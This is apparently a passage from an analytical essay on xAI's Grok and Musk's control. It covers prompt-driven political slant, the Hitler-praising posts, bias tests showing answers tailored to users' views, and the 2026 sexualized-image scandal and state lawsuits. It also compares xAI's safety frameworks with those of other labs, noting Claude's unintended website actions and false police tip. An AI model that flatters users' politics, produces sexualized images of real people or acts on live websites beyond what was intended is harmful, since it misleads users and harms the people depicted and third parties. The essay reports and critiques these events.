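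The reporters also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that, on these questions, a few sentences in the prompt produced most of the slant on X, rather than the model's training. xAI had tried to influence training too. Business Insider obtained documents instructing the workers who label its training data to mark examples of "woke ideology".

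A supporter of Musk could reply that other studies find ChatGPT and Gemini lean left, so the prompts may have corrected a bias. The Times measured which way Grok's answers moved, and answers that move right can end up at the centre. The API test also left out the threads on X that Grok reads before it replies, and those threads mattered a great deal in July. If the reporters relied on xAI's published prompts, they would also have missed the unpublished lines that the company blamed for MechaHitler.

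A chatbot's measured politics can also depend on the choice of questions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes two quizzes given to seven chatbots by its researchers. On the 62-question Political Compass Test, Grok had moved noticeably right since an earlier study, but on a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz, it came out as an "establishment liberal".

### The greatest threat to Western civilization

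Musk's influence is easiest to see in a change Grok made in July 2025. It had named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, and Musk called that answer "idiotic" and promised a fix by morning. Grok then named low fertility, one of his favourite subjects. The complaint, the promise and both answers were public, so this example does not depend on accounts from unnamed employees.

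Outsiders disagree about what changed the answer. Brookings attributes it to fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). The Decoder attributes most of Grok's shifts to prompts, and on 11 July xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". That line might make a chatbot give less weight to misinformation, but it does not mention birth rates. Grok 4 was also looking up Musk's opinions that month, so it may have found fertility in his posts without a prompt mentioning it. Chance could explain a single changed answer, though it would be quite a coincidence for the new one to match Musk's view the morning after he promised a fix.

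### Steering, carelessness or manipulation?

There is strong evidence that xAI deliberately steered Grok's general politics. Musk said publicly that he wanted different answers, xAI rewrote the prompts, and the answers changed. The alleged accidents also suggest steering, because random mistakes would sometimes have gone against Musk's wishes. The February edit protected him, and the May edit came after he complained that Grok was woke. One update after the MechaHitler episode did go the other way, but xAI soon undid it.

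Steering does not explain why Grok praised Hitler. *X lost its CEO, but it hasn't lost Musk* (Albergotti, 2025) compares the episode with Google's attempt to make Gemini depict a more diverse world, which led to pictures of Black Nazis. A company can give a model one set of values and get the opposite result. This is a good argument against the idea that xAI wanted a neo-Nazi chatbot, but it does not show that xAI had no political aim when it wrote the instructions.

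Careless editing caused most of the problems. Someone bypassed review in the middle of the night, an update restored abandoned instructions, and xAI put the "politically incorrect" line back on 15 July, a week after removing it. Even the intended changes worked unevenly. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control" and that it criticises Musk every day. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* found that Grok 4 was harsher on Musk's companies than any other model tested.

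User manipulation explains the least. Nobody tricked Grok into discussing South Africa when it was asked about baseball, and Howard's question did not mention Musk. Users did provoke some of the worst posts in July, but xAI should have expected that, because in 2016 users got Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, to praise Hitler in less than a day.

The three explanations for Grok's behavior in July are compatible. Musk wanted a less woke chatbot, his employees wrote blunt instructions without adequate testing, and extremists on X supplied material for Grok to imitate. Musk's wish is on the public record, but the claim that he put two particular employees in charge still rests on the Times's unnamed sources.

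### Tests from 2026

Musk kept promoting Grok as the alternative to woke chatbots. In March, Miller (2026) reported in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* that Musk had called Grok 4.20 "BASED", slang for unapologetically frank. Later that year, The Washington Post asked six models political questions and had a reporter score each short answer. Grok gave only left-leaning arguments 40% of the time, only right-leaning ones 33%, and both 27%, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* noted that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matched Musk's.

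Averages like these can hide differences in what a chatbot may tell different people. Timoneda wrote scripts for imaginary users who revealed their politics in small talk and then asked whether abortion should be legal. Two AI judges scored the answers in the main study from 0 (never legal) to 10 (always legal), and one of them scored a comparison of two Grok releases. In February 2026, the older Grok 3 gave answers that matched the user's politics, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 had stopped agreeing with liberals, who got answers between 3.9 and 4.7, but strong conservatives still got 0.83. Grok 4.3 refused to take a position in 85% of its abortion answers, so these scores come from a minority of its conversations. If refusals count as 5, the overall averages are 5.10 and 4.72, which makes the two versions look nearly the same.

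Climate change is a clearer example because Grok 4.3 always took a position. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, its answers scored 9.64 when it had no information about the user and 6.78 when the user was a strong sceptic. The other five models scored above 9.4 with the same sceptic. Timoneda cautions that these tests cannot show whether xAI intended any of this.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions from Sweden's election. Grok's positions were the most distinctive, and it was more favourable than the others to deporting immigrants for minor offences and to life sentences for teenagers. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, with those in Wikipedia. It found that Grokipedia moved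 the most liberal politicians further left and the most conservative further right. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money got no extra slant, which counts against the idea that the model favours his candidates.

Timoneda also ran the test on Nazism, with one set of users who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. Grok 4.3 condemned Nazism to all of them, even when they pressed it for a straight answer, and scored a perfect 10. The test used one-to-one conversations through the API, whereas Grok had praised Hitler a year earlier in hostile public threads.

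## Whether one owner's control weakened safety

Musk's warning that an AI forced to say false things is dangerous has a serious argument behind it, which treats truth-seeking as a safeguard. People supervise an AI partly by asking it questions, and a model that has learned to give comfortable answers may also give them to the engineers who check on it. A capable model will also act on the falsehoods it has learned. If a hospital's ordering system has learned to report that stocks are adequate when they are not, patients will run out of drugs.

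Musk was warning about AI years before he had Grok to sell. He has called it an existential threat since 2014 and campaigned for stricter regulation, as Fortune (2025) noted. He also personally supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies.

His theory addresses whether a model's conclusions and answers are true, but gives little guidance on how the model should respond to a user who wants to hurt somebody. A model that gave that user correct instructions for making nerve gas would still be telling the truth. Someone also has to decide what is true, and at xAI that has often been Musk, as his public complaints about Grok's answers show.

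### xAI's safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other companies promised to be open about their models' capabilities and risks. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025. xAI (2025) said an update would follow within three months, but it took six. Fortune reported that in the meantime the company released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. xAI may have tested the model privately, but outsiders had no way of knowing.

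xAI published the final version, its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), that August. One condition for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise treat as true. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. If honesty is central to that risk, as Musk could reply, then the limit is very generous, even for a test designed to provoke lies, because a model could pass while lying in 49% of cases.

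The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June. Its firmest commitment is to evaluate models before public release and release them only if xAI finds the risks acceptable. The company also promises a full assessment at least once a year. The framework lists four main risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation. Its safeguards include system prompts, filters and training models to refuse harmful requests.

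Much of the rest is optional. After a serious incident, xAI "may" shut a system down and "may" review what went wrong. The company sets no numerical limits and names no person or committee to decide which risks are acceptable, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken its main promise. But vagueness is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies and found that a company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would get only 54%, three times the median.

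The four risks do not include sexualized images of real people, although xAI wrote this version months after Grok had posted large numbers of them on X. In its defence, the company took the four risks from a European code of practice and kept the option to add others.

### What former employees said

The September 2025 report portrayed a company more interested in attention and user numbers than in truth. According to the passage in Gizmodo, some researchers told colleagues they were leaving because they disliked the sexual chatbots that xAI had released with Grok Imagine, its image and video tool. Comments made to colleagues while leaving are better evidence of motive than comments made to a reporter months later. But the researchers complained that xAI was straying from its scientific mission, which is an objection to its priorities and not necessarily to its safety.

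In February 2026, one former xAI employee told The Verge that many people had grown disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards. Another said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." That person also said Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

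"Zero safety" is an exaggeration, since xAI had a published framework and trained Grok to refuse some requests. The claim about censorship is more specific and fits Musk's public complaints about other chatbots. But it comes from one unnamed person. Musk could also dislike political filters without wanting to remove protections for children.

### Why the co-founders left

The last two of the eleven co-founders Musk recruited to xAI left in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). The Information later counted more than 50 researchers and engineers working on the Grok models who had resigned or been laid off or fired since SpaceX bought xAI in February.

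Musk attributed the February departures to a reorganisation. He also wrote on X that xAI had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution", and told staff that some employees suit the early stage of a company better than the later stages. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Musk wrote in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. The Next Web linked this admission, which was not about safety, to his complaint that xAI's coding tools could not compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

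The known reasons for leaving are mixed. Nolan reported that one co-founder left for health reasons and another to start an investment firm. The Decoder noted that several former employees had used money from the SpaceX merger to found companies. Jimmy Ba's departure is the most relevant because he had led research and safety. He thanked Musk publicly and promised to stay a friend of the team. The Next Web reported tension over demands that he improve the models' performance, which suggests a dispute more about results than about safety.

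The departures are therefore weak evidence that people left because the company was unsafe. But xAI did lose its head of safety and all the senior people who had been there from the start, who might have found it easiest to argue with Musk.

### The sexualized images

In December 2025 xAI gave all users tools to create and edit images with Grok. On X, a stranger could reply to a woman's photograph, ask Grok to put her in a transparent bikini, and have it post the altered picture publicly. New Mexico says in its complaint that Grok did this "no matter how young that individual is", according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026).

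Rankin (2026) reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that, according to Virginia, xAI's published system prompts told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily imply that someone was underage. This is a reckless default in a tool that undresses strangers in images, though there is an innocent reason for it. People often call adult women girls, and a chatbot that treats the word as a warning sign will refuse many harmless requests.

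On 22 January 2026, The New York Times estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. A University of Michigan listing of the Times article (The New York Times, 2026) gives no byline, so it doesn't show whether Mac worked on it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted 3 million sexualized images on X over eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), CCDH used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X. It judged 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, to be sexualized and applied that share to all 4.6 million.

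The two figures are compatible. The Times estimate works out to 200,000 a day and the CCDH's to about 270,000, but the CCDH also counted men and children. With a sample of 20,000, chance would move the total of 3 million by only about 1% either way. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on about 100 images, so chance could move it by about a fifth.

Misclassification is a bigger concern. Software can mistake a swimming advertisement for a sexualized picture, and neither software nor people can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* noted that the CCDH also did not assess consent. A woman who asked Grok to edit her own holiday photograph would count the same as one whose picture a stranger had altered. The 3 million figure is therefore an estimate of sexualized images, and nobody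 has published a reliable count of victims.

xAI's first response was to limit image tools on X to paying users. On 14 January X restricted the feature further, but the separate Grok app reportedly went on undressing real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The company later said that such images were "abhorrent", that it had acted promptly against "bad actors" who misused the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police.

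The word "promptly" is hard to accept because the CCDH's sample began on 29 December, 16 days before X's restriction. Blaming bad actors is also unconvincing, because about two-thirds of the images Grok posted were sexualized. People on X used Grok mainly to make such images, and anyone at the company could have seen this by looking at Grok's account.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Governments reacted within weeks. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. California opened an investigation and sent xAI a letter on 16 January ordering it to stop (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Arizona began its own inquiry (State AG Report, *AGs Step Up AI Accountability*). A large group of attorneys general, including those of Oregon and New Mexico, asked xAI how it would stop Grok from making the images, remove existing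 ones and let X users block edits of their content (Maryland Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*).

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and its subsidiaries on 23 November. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), Virginia alleges that Musk himself led the decision to use sexual content to set Grok apart from its rivals. Virginia also accuses the companies of misleading the public in January about their fixes, and says that restricting the tool to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable". It is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law.

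New Mexico followed on 1 December with an 83-page complaint (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). It sued Musk personally as well as his companies. The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualized images of New Mexicans, some of them children, and that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) pointed out that the state's press release does not give dates for the warnings. A warning before the December launch would be far more damaging to the defendants than one during the scandal.

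The images' existence is not in serious doubt, because Grok posted them publicly, two organisations estimated their number, and the company admits that people misused the tool. The claims that Musk chose this strategy, that staff warned him and that the companies deceived the public remain allegations. Rankin noted that the November lawsuits draw heavily on news reports, so any claims in them that match press coverage may simply come from it.

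### From control to harm

The case against Musk's control of xAI is a chain of four claims:

1. Musk can order changes to Grok.
2. Nobody inside the company can stop him.
3. xAI released changes with little testing.
4. Harm followed.

Musk's own posts show that he can order changes to Grok's answers. The evidence that he ordered anything related to the images is much weaker. It consists of Virginia's allegation and the former employee's claim that Musk pushed for fewer restrictions. No public document shows Musk approving the image tool or rejecting a safeguard for it.

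Shareholders and directors cannot stop Musk because they cannot outvote him. xAI also gave up a legal commitment that might have helped. In April 2023 it became a benefit corporation, a type of company with a duty to consider society as well as profit, but it quietly dropped that status in May 2024, the Future of Life Institute found. A year later, xAI was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation. The institute's reviewers found no defined authority for safety decisions at xAI and no body to advise, audit or oversee the company. Employees can object or resign, but doing so does not stop a release.

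There is good evidence that xAI did too little testing of the faulty system prompts of May and July 2025, but it is less clear that poor testing explains the images. If New Mexico is right that testers warned the company, xAI did test Grok and ignored the warnings. That would be worse than carelessness, and more testing would not have fixed it.

Harm followed, but Musk's control may not have caused it, because a company with an independent board might have released the same tool. The best available check is to compare xAI with companies that have other owners.

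### Companies with other owners

The July 2026 index covers nine companies. A panel of seven experts graded them, with 4.3 as the highest possible score.

| Company | Ownership and control | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation; an independent trust gains the power to choose most of the board | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation | C | 2.28 |
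| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, a for-profit company | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | For-profit; Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX; Musk has more than 80% of the votes | F | 0.65 |
| Mistral | For-profit | F | 0.33 |

The two companies with special legal structures ranked highest, which fits the theory that ownership matters. But Google DeepMind did nearly as well without one, and Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek scored below xAI. Meta is the most useful comparison because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also controls the votes. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Zuckerberg and Musk controlled their companies throughout, so control cannot explain why one rose and the other fell.

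The grades partly measure how open a company is, and xAI did not answer the institute's latest survey. The reviewers also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the new framework appeared. xAI's F for current harms is harder to dismiss, because the reviewers based their criticism on the images.

Two other AI companies took precautions in the autumn of 2026 after their models misbehaved. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case Claude sent a false tip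 to a Philadelphia police site, and the police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident.

Anthropic's unusual structure did not prevent the failure, and the company's monitoring was slow. But OpenAI gave up a product launch for safety, and Anthropic gave up a useful way of testing. xAI restricted Grok's image tools only after a worldwide scandal.

OpenAI's record also shows the limits of nonprofit control. Its leaders can override its internal safety advisers, according to the Future of Life Institute. In January 2026 it fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT, though it gave a different reason. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

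### Ownership, haste or commercial pressure?

Commercial pressure best explains why xAI went into sexual content. OpenAI, which has different owners, also planned an erotica feature, and xAI had more reason to take risks because few people paid for Grok. Nolan cited a Financial Times report that Musk was frustrated when xAI's chatbot companions were used less than he expected. But commercial pressure does not explain why xAI let strangers digitally undress real people. Other developers wanted customers too, yet Virginia says most major ones had blocked sexualized images to prevent exactly that.

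Haste is a good explanation for the bad prompts of 2025, which xAI mostly removed within days, but a poor one for the images. A company that had only rushed would have switched the image tool off once it saw the results, but xAI first put it behind a paywall and then reportedly left it working in the Grok app.

Musk's control helps explain that slow response. At a company with a strong safety committee, someone other than the chief executive could have demanded a halt in the first week. At xAI the decision depended on what Musk wanted, and he may have regarded such limits as censorship. The comparison with Meta suggests that an owner's priorities matter more than the size of his stake. Musk's control also makes it harder for him to blame anyone else, because he could have had the tool switched off on the first day.
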